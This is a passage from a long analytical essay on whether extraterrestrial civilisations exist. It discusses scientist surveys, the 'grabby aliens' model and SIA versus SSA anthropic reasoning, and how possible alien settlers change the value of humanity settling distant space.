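Surveys are another way to summarise the uncertainty. For *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (2025), Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues emailed 1,176 astrobiologists in February 2024 to ask whether they agreed that basic life likely exists somewhere beyond Earth, and 521 answered. Later surveys of the same community about complex and intelligent life had response rates of 37% and 38%, compared with 45% for the first.

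| Likely to exist somewhere in the universe | Astrobiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| Life of at least a basic kind | 86.6% |
| Organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria | 67.4% |
| Organisms at least as intelligent as humans | 58.2% |

Less than 2% disagreed about basic life and 10.2% about intelligent life. The others who didn't agree were neutral. Agreement fell most between basic and complex life, so astrobiologists seem to think that step is less likely than the one from complex to intelligent life.

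Vickers and colleagues also put the first question to 534 other scientists, and 88.4% agreed. This suggests that astrobiologists' agreement isn't simply due to people who already believe in aliens choosing the field. The other scientists were somewhat more likely to disagree strongly (2.4%, compared with 0.4% of astrobiologists). Physicists and biologists gave similar answers, despite the common belief that physicists are more optimistic.

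The 86.6% agreement rate is the share of respondents who think life elsewhere is likely, not the probability that it exists. Someone who put the chance at 55% could agree, and so could someone who was almost certain. The statements also cover the whole universe, which may be far larger than the part we can see. A scientist could agree while believing that the nearest life beyond Earth is $10^{30}$ light-years away, far beyond any galaxy humans could reach.

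For the same reason, the surveys don't contradict Sandberg and colleagues' model. Before accounting for our failure to detect other civilisations, the model gives a 62% chance that one exists within the observable universe alone, so anyone who accepted it should agree that intelligent life is likely somewhere. None of the surveys included a question about sentience. The question on complex organisms comes closest, but complex organisms include trees as well as animals.

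### Why many planets are not enough

Peter Vickers, who led the surveys, thinks even pessimists should have agreed that basic life likely exists elsewhere. He imagines 100 billion billion habitable worlds, each with a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of life starting. The expected number of worlds with life is then $10^{20} \times 10^{-18}$, or 100. He adds that the chance can't be zero, because life started on Earth.

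The chance of life arising on a planet could be above zero and still be too small to make life elsewhere likely. If it were $10^{-30}$, the expected number of planets with life among $10^{20}$ would be one ten-billionth. Even a chance of $10^{-18}$ may be too optimistic, since one version of Totani's model gives a rate of about one origin per $10^{39}$ stars for a 45-letter ribozyme. The chance of life is uncertain by more than twenty orders of magnitude, compared with only a few for the number of planets. We can't conclude that life elsewhere is likely from the number of planets alone. We would also need a lower limit for the chance of life, and nobody has found one.

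Vickers also argues that there is no compelling reason to think life needs astronomically rare conditions. Even if that is true, it doesn't give us a reason to think life is common. Assuming that Earth is typical doesn't help either. Kipping and Lewis note that someone who reasoned this way before seeing other planets would have expected most of them to have oceans. We had to evolve somewhere with surface water, so finding it here told us little about other planets. Our existence doesn't depend on having a planet like Neptune nearby, so the same reasoning would have correctly predicted that such planets are common.

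Vickers's conclusion follows if the universe is large enough, but in that case it gives no reason to expect life in any other galaxy we can see.

Vickers suggests also reporting a figure that excludes neutral votes, since scientists may choose "neutral" to avoid the risk of being wrong. This would raise agreement about basic life to 97.8%. But a scientist may also choose "neutral" because they think we know too little to say whether life is likely, which is a substantive answer and arguably the best one. Excluding those votes makes the field look more confident than it is.

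### The polls on K2-18b and Mars

In 2025 the same group polled astrobiologists soon after the announcements about K2-18b and the Cheyava Falls rock on Mars. Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2026), in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*, asked whether scientists had "probably" found life in each case:

| | K2-18b | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 496 | 424 |
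| Agree | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Disagree | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Of whom strongly disagree | 35.1% | 11.1% |

Astrobiologists took the Martian evidence more seriously than the K2-18b evidence, but most of the difference came from fewer people strongly rejecting it. Vickers (2026) suggests in *Could it be aliens?* that this may be because scientists could study the rock directly and in much more detail than a distant atmosphere. The K2-18b poll closed on 6 May 2025, less than three weeks after the announcement, so it couldn't reflect most of the later work that weakened the claim.

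The team also converted the answers into average degrees of belief, counting "strongly disagree" as 5%, "disagree" as 25%, "neutral" as 50%, "agree" as 75% and "strongly agree" as 95%. The averages were 28.4% for K2-18b and 40.8% for Mars. These figures are almost certainly too high, because about half of each comes from neutral votes, and a scientist may choose "neutral" to avoid speculating.

Vickers and colleagues tried three other conversions and got 25.5% to 34.3% for K2-18b and 39.4% to 43.8% for Mars. They describe the results as robust, but all of these conversions count a neutral vote as 50%. If neutral votes count as 10% instead, the averages fall to about 17% for K2-18b and 25% for Mars. The Mars claim still ranks higher, so the comparison is more reliable than either figure.

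Polls like these are useful for checking headlines about what "scientists believe" and for tracking how opinion changes. The group plans to repeat the surveys on life in general every five years and the other two in 2028. But the respondents know roughly the same facts about chemistry, Earth's history and the searches so far, so their votes aren't hundreds of separate pieces of evidence. Someone who has already taken those facts into account should change their mind very little on learning that 86.6% of astrobiologists agree.

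## Models of expanding civilisations and reasoning from our own existence

The surveys and most versions of the Drake equation leave out when humanity appeared. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and its smallest stars will shine for trillions of years. If civilisations can arise throughout that time, ours is very early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) suggests that we are early because expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which nobody like us can appear.

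### Why humanity looks early

The argument starts from Carter's law that a planet's chance of producing a civilisation grows as the $n$th power of the time it stays habitable, where $n$ is the number of hard steps. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, and some last 2,000 times as long. If their planets stay habitable, most civilisations should arise around small stars in the distant future.

Hanson and colleagues combined this law with estimates of when stars form and when nearby stellar explosions become rare enough for complex life. The table gives the highest share of civilisations that would have appeared by today in the versions they tried:

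| Hard steps | Longest time any planet stays habitable | Share of civilisations that appear by today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 billion years | At most 12% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | At most 10% |
| 6 | 10 billion years | At most 11% |

These are strict limits on how long planets last. If some stay habitable for more than a trillion years, the share falls below 1% for two or more steps.

Our place in the history of the universe would be typical if no new civilisations could arise after some cutoff in the fairly near cosmic future. Suppose the chance that a region has produced a civilisation grows as the sixth power of the universe's age, until a cutoff at $D$ billion years. The share of all civilisations that appear by today is then $(13.8/D)^6$, which is 7 in a million for a cutoff at 100 billion years, 11% for 20 billion and half for 15.5 billion. Expanding civilisations could cause the cutoff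 if no new civilisation can arise in a region they have taken over, and it would then apply to every kind of life on every kind of planet.

### Fitting the model

In the model, expanding civilisations start at random places, spread in all directions at the same speed and visibly change the regions they take. They stop only where they meet each other. Three numbers determine everything else:

| Number | Evidence used to estimate it | Estimate |
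|---|---|---|
| Power $n$, which sets how steeply the chance of a new expanding civilisation rises with time | Timing of events on Earth | 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12 |
| Rate at which expanding civilisations start | Humanity's date | Known to within about a factor of two |
| Speed of expansion | The absence of visible alien regions in the sky | More than half of light speed |

The team estimated the power $n$ from two gaps in Earth's timeline, the about 0.4 billion years before life appeared and the about 1.1 billion years left for complex life. If only hard steps took up time, each gap should average $5.4/(n+1)$ billion years. The early gap gives $n = 12.5$ and the time left gives $n = 3.9$, so the two gaps constrain $n$ only loosely.

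To estimate the rate, Hanson and colleagues make the bolder assumption that humanity has some chance of becoming an expanding civilisation within about 10 million years. They therefore treat today's date as a random draw from the dates on which such civilisations start. In their view, the date is evidence about the rate even if our descendants never expand.

The speed estimate comes from a selection effect. On average, when a new expanding civilisation starts, others already control a third to a half of the universe. If they spread slowly, most of their regions should look much larger in our sky than the full Moon. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they arrive soon after the first light from their region does, so few observers see them before they arrive.

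An empty sky is much less surprising if civilisations expand fast. Of all the places and times from which light could have reached us, settlers moving at speed $s$ would already have arrived from a fraction $(s/c)^3$, where $c$ is the speed of light. At half of light speed, this leaves seven eighths from which we could see a civilisation that had not yet arrived, compared with only 27% at 90% of light speed. If the changes civilisations make are too subtle for our telescopes, though, the empty sky can't be used to estimate their speed, and astronomers might one day find long circular borders between regions.

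With all three numbers in place, the model implies that expanding civilisations now control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they will meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If the power is 6 and civilisations expand at half the speed of light, the middle half of the estimates for this first meeting runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. If the power is 12 and they expand at three quarters of the speed of light, it runs from 0.2 to 0.9 billion years.

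If expanding civilisations develop from quiet ones, the model also limits how many quiet ones there can be. There must be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each expanding one for us to expect even one other civilisation in the Milky Way's whole history. Even if quiet civilisations last a million years, the ratio must be above 10 million for us to expect one that is active now. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading to other galaxies should therefore expect searches for signals from other civilisations in the Milky Way to fail.

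### Are the planets of small stars habitable?

Much of this depends on whether civilisations can arise around red dwarfs. These stars are dim, so a planet has to orbit closely to stay warm, which exposes it to flares and can leave one side permanently facing the star. It may also lose its atmosphere early. Overcoming Bias' *Kipping on Grabby Aliens* quotes David Kipping's simpler explanation of when we appeared, which is that creatures like us can't develop around red dwarfs and aggressive expansion doesn't happen for some reason. Kipping also objects that nobody knows whether the hard-steps model is true, and that no experiment could refute the idea of aliens who expand at almost the speed of light.

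Hanson and colleagues reply that the puzzle goes away only if small stars are almost completely unsuitable, not just worse than the Sun. They also think the usual objections assume that life elsewhere must follow Earth's path. Many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where flares and a permanent night side would matter much less.

That reply doesn't account for how a small handicap at each step compounds. A reader of the forum version of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* commented that planets of small stars may have less energy available for life. If evolution there has a tenth of Earth's chance of completing each step in a given time, completing six hard steps is a million times less likely, which cancels the whole benefit of the planets lasting ten times as long.

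Humanity's early appearance is also only mildly surprising if long-lived planets are excluded. If planets stay habitable for at most 10 billion years, humanity would be in roughly the first tenth of civilisations, a position with a one-in-ten chance. The case for a deadline on when civilisations can appear is strong only if planets can stay habitable for much longer than Earth and several of the evolutionary steps to civilisation were hard.

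### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Even then, the date we appeared counts as evidence only if we may treat ourselves as a random draw from all civilisations, including those that would appear trillions of years from now. Philosophers disagree about this, and most of the debate is about two rules.

Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin out of sight. If it lands heads, two people wake up in separate rooms, both wearing red hats. If it lands tails, ten people wake up, five in red hats and five in blue. You wake up in one of the rooms and know all this. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

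The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Before you look at your hat, you could be one of two people if the coin landed heads or one of ten if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 2/12, or 17%. If you then see a red hat, you could be one of two people on heads or one of five on tails, so the probability of heads rises to 2/7, or 29%.

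Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. Somebody would have woken up whichever way the coin landed, so waking up isn't evidence for either result, and the probability of heads starts at 50%. A red hat was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 50% chance if it landed tails, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 67%.

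SSA also requires a choice of reference class, the group from which you imagine being drawn. The 67% figure comes from including everyone in the experiment. If the group includes only people in red hats, you would have a red hat on either outcome, so the probability of heads stays at 50%.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours hypotheses on which the most civilisations appear early and see an empty sky, while the self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours those on which such civilisations are a large share of the total. Hanson and colleagues' argument follows the SSA pattern, since a deadline on when civilisations can appear prevents most of the much later ones from existing.

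Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin, 2020) describes an example from Nick Bostrom in which physicists have two equally good theories. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other a trillion times as many. Before the physicists run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because SIA already favours the second theory by a trillion to one. Bostrom considers this absurd.

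SSA leads to the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If the total will be 200 billion, half of all people are among the first 100 billion, but if it will be 200 trillion, only one in 2,000 is. With all humans as the reference class, our being among the first 100 billion therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. SIA cancels this, because the larger total contains 1,000 times as many people. But *SIA and the Two Dimensional Doomsday Argument* notes that SIA still gives a pessimistic result once the Great Filter is taken into account.

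Turchin argues that the choice of rule hardly matters if the universe is large enough, because both crowded and empty regions exist and most observers live in the crowded ones. His argument works if conditions vary from region to region, but if life is equally hard to start everywhere and we don't know how hard, the two rules still disagree.

### How the silence limits crowding

On its own, SIA would favour the most crowded universe possible. It does not once we take into account that no other civilisation has settled Earth, because in too crowded a universe, expanding civilisations would leave hardly any room for observers like us.

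Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of expanding civilisations that started close enough and early enough to have reached Earth by now. The chance that none did is $e^{-\lambda}$. If a fixed share of civilisations expand, the number at our stage with nobody around them is proportional to

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda}$$

Under SIA, this is how much weight each value of $\lambda$ gains:

| Expected arrivals by now, $\lambda$ | Chance that none arrived | SIA weight, relative to $\lambda = 1$ |
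|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 1 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.001 |

If every order of magnitude seemed equally likely beforehand, there is now a 95% probability that $\lambda$ lies between 0.025 and 3.7. That range spans only about two orders of magnitude, even if the prior covered 100. SIA therefore implies that the universe is about as crowded as it can be without making our empty surroundings surprising.

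In 2019 the researcher Lukas Finnveden used this reasoning to estimate how much space would be left for humanity. He started from a version of Sandberg and colleagues' estimates in which life is rarer, and assumed that probes travel at 80% of light speed. He then simulated civilisations spreading through every galaxy our descendants could reach. In the simulations, other civilisations have taken an average of 95% of that space by the time anyone from Earth arrives.

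Finnveden's summary adds that if humanity did not expand into space, others would eventually reach about 70% of the remaining 5%. The main simulation gives 64%, and changing the assumptions moves the figure between roughly 50% and 80%. So a little under 2% of reachable space would stay empty without us. The 5% is an average, raised by the possibilities in which civilisations are rarer. At the middle estimate of how common civilisations are, Earth's probes get to only 0.5% of reachable space first.

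These results barely depend on the prior, as long as it gives non-negligible weight to the narrow range where $\lambda$ is near 1. They depend completely on SIA and on the assumption that travel between galaxies is possible. The physicist S. Jay Olson similarly found, in a 2020 calculation with SIA, that even a survey of the whole sky that detected no expanding civilisations would lower the estimated density of such civilisations by only about a factor of ten.

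### Does SIA put the filter ahead of us?

The limit applies only to civilisations that expand, so there could be any number that stay on their home planets. SIA favours there being many of these. *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010) concludes that much of the Great Filter probably lies in our future.

One explanation of the silence is that one planet in a million reaches our stage and every civilisation then expands. Another is that every planet reaches our stage and one civilisation in a million expands. Both produce the same number of expanding civilisations, so the silence isn't evidence for one over the other. But the second has a million times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA favours it by a million to one. Somebody who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the second explanation should end with odds of 1,000 to 1 in its favour.

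*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a Center on Long-Term Risk study by Tristan Cook, attributes a general version of this result to Olson and the philosopher Toby Ord. If $f$ is the fraction of civilisations that go on to expand, updating on both SIA and the silence multiplies the prior probability of each value of $f$ by $1/f$. The silence fixes the number that expand, so a smaller $f$ allows more civilisations like ours. If every order of magnitude between 1% and 100% is equally likely at first, the probability that fewer than one in ten expand rises from 50% to 91%.

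Sandberg and colleagues consider the silence weak evidence of danger ahead because the early steps could easily be very hard. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that SIA gives overwhelming reason to reject very hard early steps, which removes their grounds for reassurance.

Other rules can also lead to pessimism. Grace's thesis, whose abstract appears in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), compares three principles for this kind of reasoning. Two of them always imply that people have underestimated the risk of extinction, while the third, SSA, implies this only for some values of the model's parameters.

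*SIA won't doom you* objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and we know roughly how old the galaxy is. If frequent stellar explosions held back complex life everywhere until recently, for example, the galaxy could now have many civilisations of about our age, none of which has had time to spread. SIA would also favour this possibility, which requires no future disaster. But conditions would have to have improved almost simultaneously across many galaxies, which is unlikely because galaxies differ so much.

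An expanding civilisation might run detailed simulations of civilisations at our stage. Bostrom estimates that the resources of our supercluster of galaxies could support $10^{29}$ simulated human lives per second. If a trillion people live before humanity expands, simulating that many would take $10^{-17}$ of those resources for one second. SIA could therefore favour the hypothesis that civilisations survive and run such simulations over the hypothesis that nearly all of them fail. Our existence would then be better evidence that we are simulated than that we are doomed. This blocks the inference that a filter lies ahead of us, but only for people who accept that simulated people would have experiences like ours.

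Turchin applies SIA to an earlier step. If life can travel between stars, a single origin could spread to 10 billion planets in a galaxy that would otherwise have one living planet. Even if only one in a million regions of the universe allowed this, SIA would give odds of 10,000 to 1 that we live in such a region. Abiogenesis could then be extremely difficult without being the reason civilisations are rare in our galaxy. This is a practical example of Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, because SIA gives these high odds even though nobody has found life on any other planet.

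### Why the update can also be modest

Odds of a million to one suggest that SIA must multiply the expected number of civilisations enormously. The researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that it often doesn't. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a planet produces a civilisation, with prior mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. SIA weights each possible value of $p$ by $p$ itself, which multiplies the mean by

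$$1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}$$

If $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, its mean rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Finding one lifeless planet then brings the mean back to 1/2.

Armstrong applied SIA to Sandberg and colleagues' estimates and found that it raises the expected number of civilisations per planet by a factor of about seven. This factor is the product of two increases. In Sandberg and colleagues' model, life starts on almost every habitable planet or almost none, with about equal probability. SIA nearly rules out the second case, which doubles the average fraction of habitable planets with life. The fraction of living planets that develop intelligence lies between 0.001 and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and SIA raises its average from 0.14 to 0.5.

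Yet the same update nearly eliminates the 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The average hardly changes because the cases with many civilisations already contributed nearly all of it. The same happens in Bostrom's example, where two theories are equally likely and one implies a trillion times as many observers. SIA multiplies the odds in favour of that theory by a trillion but only doubles the expected number of observers.

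Other priors give much larger factors. If $p$ is far below 1 and its order of magnitude follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, SIA raises the mean of $p$ about 200-fold. Armstrong's result is therefore a reason to do the calculation before assuming that SIA makes civilisations common, but it doesn't support the idea that we are alone.

### The same model under both rules

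Cook put Hanson and colleagues' model through both rules, using three priors for how easily civilisations arise. The middle prior makes the expected number in the observable universe about as likely to be above one as below it. Cook then updated on humanity's date, Earth's habitable span and the absence of visible expanding civilisations. The table gives the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe:

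| Rule | Optimistic prior | Middle prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| SSA, drawn from civilisations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, drawn from all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |

SIA and the SSA version in the second row give different answers from the same physics and observations. Under SIA, our descendants would almost certainly meet other expanding civilisations. Under the SSA version, there is about an 85% chance that no others will ever exist in our future light cone, the region of space and time that anything leaving Earth now could reach.

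In one crowded scenario that fits the evidence especially well, about 7,000 expanding civilisations start in a volume the size of the observable universe and already control 22% of it. Only 2.5% of civilisations like ours become expanders. The expanders travel at 80% of light speed, and the first is likely to become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years. If humanity expanded, it would get about 0.1% of the space it could otherwise have reached, even less than Finnveden's average.

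The 85% estimate under SSA is much less secure than the SIA estimate, because it depends on which stars have habitable planets. If no planet stays habitable for much longer than Earth, humanity isn't early and there is no need for a deadline. Cook's prior makes this quite likely. When Cook instead assumes that some planets certainly stay habitable for at least 20 billion years, the probability that we are alone falls from 85% to about 30%. Learning whether civilisations can arise around red dwarfs could therefore change the SSA estimate a lot, though it would hardly change the SIA estimate.

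Cook also accuses Hanson and colleagues of switching reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps by treating Earth as typical of planets that last about 5 billion years, but find humanity early by comparing it with civilisations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. If we consider only planets like Earth, several hard steps are plausible but we aren't particularly early. If we consider all planets, our presence on a short-lived one suggests that there were few hard steps, because with many steps nearly everyone would live around a long-lived star. On this view, the evidence never supports both conditions that make humanity look early.

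Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, on Overcoming Bias, that Cook's objection repeats the original puzzle. He argues that we have to accept either few hard steps or short-lived planets only if there is no deadline. A deadline would prevent life from using the extra time on a planet that could last 4,000 times as long as Earth, so finding ourselves on a short-lived planet would no longer be strange. Hanson adds that Cook's priors favour the conclusion from the start, because their middle value for the longest habitable lifetime is about 10 billion years, while Hanson puts the actual median lifetime of planets at 5,000 billion.

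Hanson is right that a deadline is compatible with many hard steps and long-lived planets. But a planet may not stay habitable for its whole lifetime, and nobody has measured how long planets of small stars stay habitable. A deadline, few hard steps or short habitable lifetimes could each explain the date of our appearance, and we can't determine from that date which is correct. I'd therefore treat the 40% to 50% figure as an estimate of how full the universe is only if the deadline explanation is true.

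### Counting the choices of one's copies

Some philosophers avoid choosing between SIA and SSA by asking how to act instead of what to believe. In a large enough universe, many people have exactly the same memories and evidence as you, so they will reason as you do and reach the same decision. Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, you choose as if deciding for all of them.

The coin toss shows how this works. Suppose everyone in a red hat can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. Everybody keeps the probability of tails at 50%, and all the people in red hats make the same choice. At a price of $c$ dollars, heads means that two people lose $c$ each, while tails means that five people gain $1 - c$ each. If they care about the group's total winnings, they should buy as long as

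$$5(1 - c) > 2c$$

The highest price worth paying for the ticket is 5/7 of a dollar, or about 71 cents. Someone using SIA would pay the same, because SIA gives tails a probability of 5/7 after they see a red hat. Even without any change in probability, the ticket is worth more than 50 cents because the decision to buy it takes effect five times on tails and only twice on heads.

If they care about average winnings per person in the experiment, heads costs an average of $c$ and tails gains an average of $(1 - c)/2$, because half of the ten people have blue hats and no ticket. The highest price is now 33 cents, which matches the probability of tails under SSA. What people value can therefore affect their decisions in the same way as a rule about probability.

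Cook finds that people who want to maximise total welfare, and who count their copies' choices, should act as if there were a 0.2% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. People who want to maximise average welfare should act as if the chance were 89%, on the middle prior. These figures are weights for making decisions, so someone can act on the 0.2% and still believe that we may well be alone.

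For those who care about the total, counting copies also greatly weakens Grace's argument. If only one civilisation in 1,000 ever expands, there can be 1,000 times as many civilisations like ours as if all of them did, but only one in 1,000 of those can influence anything beyond its own neighbourhood. Finnveden points out that these two effects roughly cancel. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore give a filter ahead about as much weight as it had before any reasoning from our own existence, even though SIA makes it look almost certain.

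## What settling distant space adds if others might settle it

The best-known argument for settling distant space is based on the number of people who could live there. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about $10^{13}$ stars. If a civilisation built computers around all of them and ran simulated people, it could support about $10^{38}$ human lives per century. Every second of delay would therefore mean about $10^{29}$ fewer lives. With ten billion biological humans per star instead, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

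The larger figure counts only if simulated people can be conscious, which is disputed, but the smaller one doesn't depend on this. Both depend on assuming that the extra lives would be worth living, that creating them is good, and that lives in the far future matter about as much as lives today.

They also assume that the supercluster will stay empty unless humans fill it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled much of it before we arrive, but his main argument ignores this. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, list three candidates for settling space if humans went extinct: a civilisation descended from other animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, and artificial intelligence that humans had built and lost control of.

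### Subtracting what others would have done

To find what settlement adds, we have to subtract whatever would have happened in the same places without us:

$$\text{gain} = R \times (V_h - s \times V_a)$$

- $R$ is the share of reachable space that humanity would take.
- $s$ is the fraction of that space which others would otherwise take.
- $V_h$ is the value of each unit of space under human control.
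- $V_a$ is the value of each unit under the others' control.

In Finnveden's simulations, which used the self-indication assumption (SIA), $R$ was 5% on average and $s$ was about 0.7. If we set $V_h$ to 1, the gain is a share of reachable space under human use.

If other civilisations would use space as well as we would, the gain is 5% × (1 − 0.7), or 1.5%. If their use of it would have no value, the gain is 5%. If they would do as much harm as we would do good, the gain is 8.5%, because settlers from Earth would create value on the whole 5% and prevent harm on 3.5%.

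The gain can also be negative, even if humanity's future is good. This happens when the others would use space more than about 1.4 times (1/0.7) as well as we would. Whether alien values are likely to be better or worse than ours is hard to judge, so it helps to first see how much the gain depends on the other terms.

Some models of expanding civilisations imply a higher $s$. In the discussion of *What Is At Stake?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, a co-author of the previous section's model says that such civilisations will eventually take all of space. If $s$ is 1 and the values are equal, settlers from Earth would add nothing.

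Ships travelling at 80% of light speed could reach about 10 billion galaxies, so a gain of 1.5% is 150 million galaxies. Discounting for other civilisations therefore doesn't make the distant future unimportant compared with near-term concerns such as next year's harvest, but the discount does matter when choosing between ways of influencing the distant future.

The formula also leaves out the value lost while space remains unsettled. If humans settled a galaxy a billion years before anyone else could, they could use a billion years of starlight that would otherwise go to waste. $V_a$ should therefore be the value others could get from whatever was left when they arrived.

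### A small chance of being alone

Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is alone in the affectable universe and always will be. In that case the gain is 100%, because every galaxy we settled would otherwise have stayed empty. The figures above apply to the remaining 90%.

| Value of others' use of space, if ours is 1 | Gain if others exist | Expected gain with a 10% chance of being alone | Share of the expected gain that comes from being alone |
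|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 11.4% | 88% |
| 0 | 5% | 14.5% | 69% |
| −1 | 8.5% | 17.7% | 57% |

So a 10% chance of being alone accounts for most of the expected gain in every row. If others would use space as well as we would, even a 1.5% chance would account for half of the gain. This is a simplification, since Finnveden's 5% is an average that includes some fairly empty universes, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figure.

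The same thing happens to $s$. On average in this mixture, humanity would take 14.5% of reachable space, and others would take 3.15 percentage points of that if we didn't. They would therefore recover only 22% of what we failed to take, even though there is a 90% chance that they exist and would recover 70%.

Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill disagree on roughly this point. Ord proposed a framework in which the value of humanity's future is its average value over time multiplied by how long it lasts. MacAskill objected that this leaves out everyone who isn't human. He suggested that one could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving on Earth if humans went extinct, put the same chance on aliens settling the systems we would have settled, and expect such civilisations to be about as valuable as ours. If aliens will settle the galaxy anyway, its resources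 will be used even if humans go extinct, and preventing our extinction only changes how they are used.

If those two chances are independent, space stays empty after human extinction only 1% of the time. MacAskill offers these numbers as a defensible view and not as his own estimate, and the first one looks high. A second technological species could evolve from animals that already have brains, so life and complex cells wouldn't have to originate again. But if human intelligence was itself a hard step, the billion or so years Earth has left would probably not be enough for a second such species to evolve. The new species would also have to expand into space, which it might never do.

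A successor on Earth would reduce the loss from human extinction even if there were no aliens, and it might not arrive too late. Galaxies move out of reach so slowly that a delay of ten million years would make only about 0.2% of them unreachable. If there were a 90% chance that an equally valuable successor would arise and expand into space, the loss from human extinction would be about a tenth of that in the first row of the table.

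Riché (2025), in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, quotes Ord's reply that we are more likely to be alone in the affectable universe. Ord added that civilisations could interact in many ways and that it isn't clear which model is best, but he accepted that some of the possibilities are plausible and simple enough to be worth analysing.

If Ord is right about the odds that we are alone, ignoring aliens gives a good approximation of what settling distant space adds. Given a 50% chance that we are alone, more than 98% of the expected gain comes from that possibility if others would make equally good use of space, and 95% does if their use would be worthless. Sandberg and colleagues' model supports odds of this kind, though the argument for such odds depends heavily on how rarely life might start. Their model does not use the self-indication assumption (SIA), and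 that choice matters more here than any observation made so far.

### How counting copies reverses the result

The mixture above is for one humanity making one decision. Someone who follows anthropic decision theory and counts the choices of all their copies also has to include how many copies exist in each possibility.

Suppose that, in a very large universe, there are $K$ times as many civilisations with exactly our evidence if civilisations are common as if they are rare. All of them make the same decision, so the gains in the first row of the table become:

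- Civilisations are rare: 0.1 × 100 = 10
- Civilisations are common: 0.9 × 1.5 × $K$ = 1.35$K$

The two are equal when $K$ is about 7.4. If $K$ is 1,000, the crowded case supplies more than 99% of the total, and the fraction that others would recover rises from 22% back to almost 70%. The number of copies can be enormous in both cases, but only the ratio between the two numbers matters. A ratio of 1,000 is modest, since estimates of how common civilisations are differ by far more than that.

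SIA gives the same ranking by changing the probabilities instead. When $K$ is 1,000, the chance of being alone falls from 10% to about one in 9,000, and the expected gain falls from 11.4% to 1.5%.

Two people who agree about chemistry, evolution and the lack of any sign of aliens can therefore reach estimates of what settlement adds that differ by a factor of seven. Better telescopes would narrow the range of possible densities, but they wouldn't show whether to count copies.

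### Would others recover most of what we lost?

Riché states the crowded view as two hypotheses. The "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" is that civilisations will claim most of the resources humanity could have claimed, whether or not humanity ever expands, which means $s$ is close to 1 in the formula. The "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that humanity would produce about as much value from each unit of resources as other civilisations would, which means $V_a$ is close to $V_h$. If both hold, the gain is close to zero. Riché calls this combination the "Existence Neutrality Hypothesis" and notes that it conflicts with Bostrom's argument.

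*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, a later post in the same series, estimates $s$ from existing models:

| How possibilities are weighted | From Finnveden's model | From Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies don't count | At most 1% | At most 50% |
| By number of copies and by the resources each would take | 64% | 84% |
| By number of copies only | Probably a little over 64% | 90% |

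The 84% in the title comes from the middle row. Giving more weight to universes in which humanity would take more space lowers the estimate, because those universes are emptier. Riché read the figure off a published graph by measuring areas, so its second digit is unreliable. More importantly, the 84% is a weight for making decisions, not a forecast. Riché says that anyone who considers only the direct effects of their own choices can mostly ignore the hypothesis.

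One correction is for resources that run out before anyone else arrives, which could take 40 billion years or more. Riché gives a 50% chance that the main energy source will barely decay, as with dark matter or free hydrogen, and a 20% chance that a successor on Earth makes the delay short. In the remaining 30% of cases, about a fifth of the resources are lost. The average loss is therefore 6%, which lowers the 84% to 79%.

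That is generous, because nobody knows how to power anything with dark matter. If only stars count and Earth produces no successor, the loss is the full fifth and the estimate falls to 67%. Settlement would then add 33% of the resources humanity would take, rather than 16%.

Riché argues that people who are unsure whether to count copies should act as if copies count, but concedes that the argument isn't fully rigorous. If there are a million copies, even a 1% credence that they count makes that view's expected stakes about 10,000 times larger than the rival view's.

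I don't find this convincing, because it works only if we measure both views by their total effect across all copies, which is the point in dispute. If we measured the gain per civilisation instead, the two views would have comparable stakes, and someone who gave them equal weight would put the gain about halfway between 1.5% and 11.4%. MacAskill dislikes a similar argument, about the tiny chance that value could grow exponentially forever, because it lets a very small probability determine everything.

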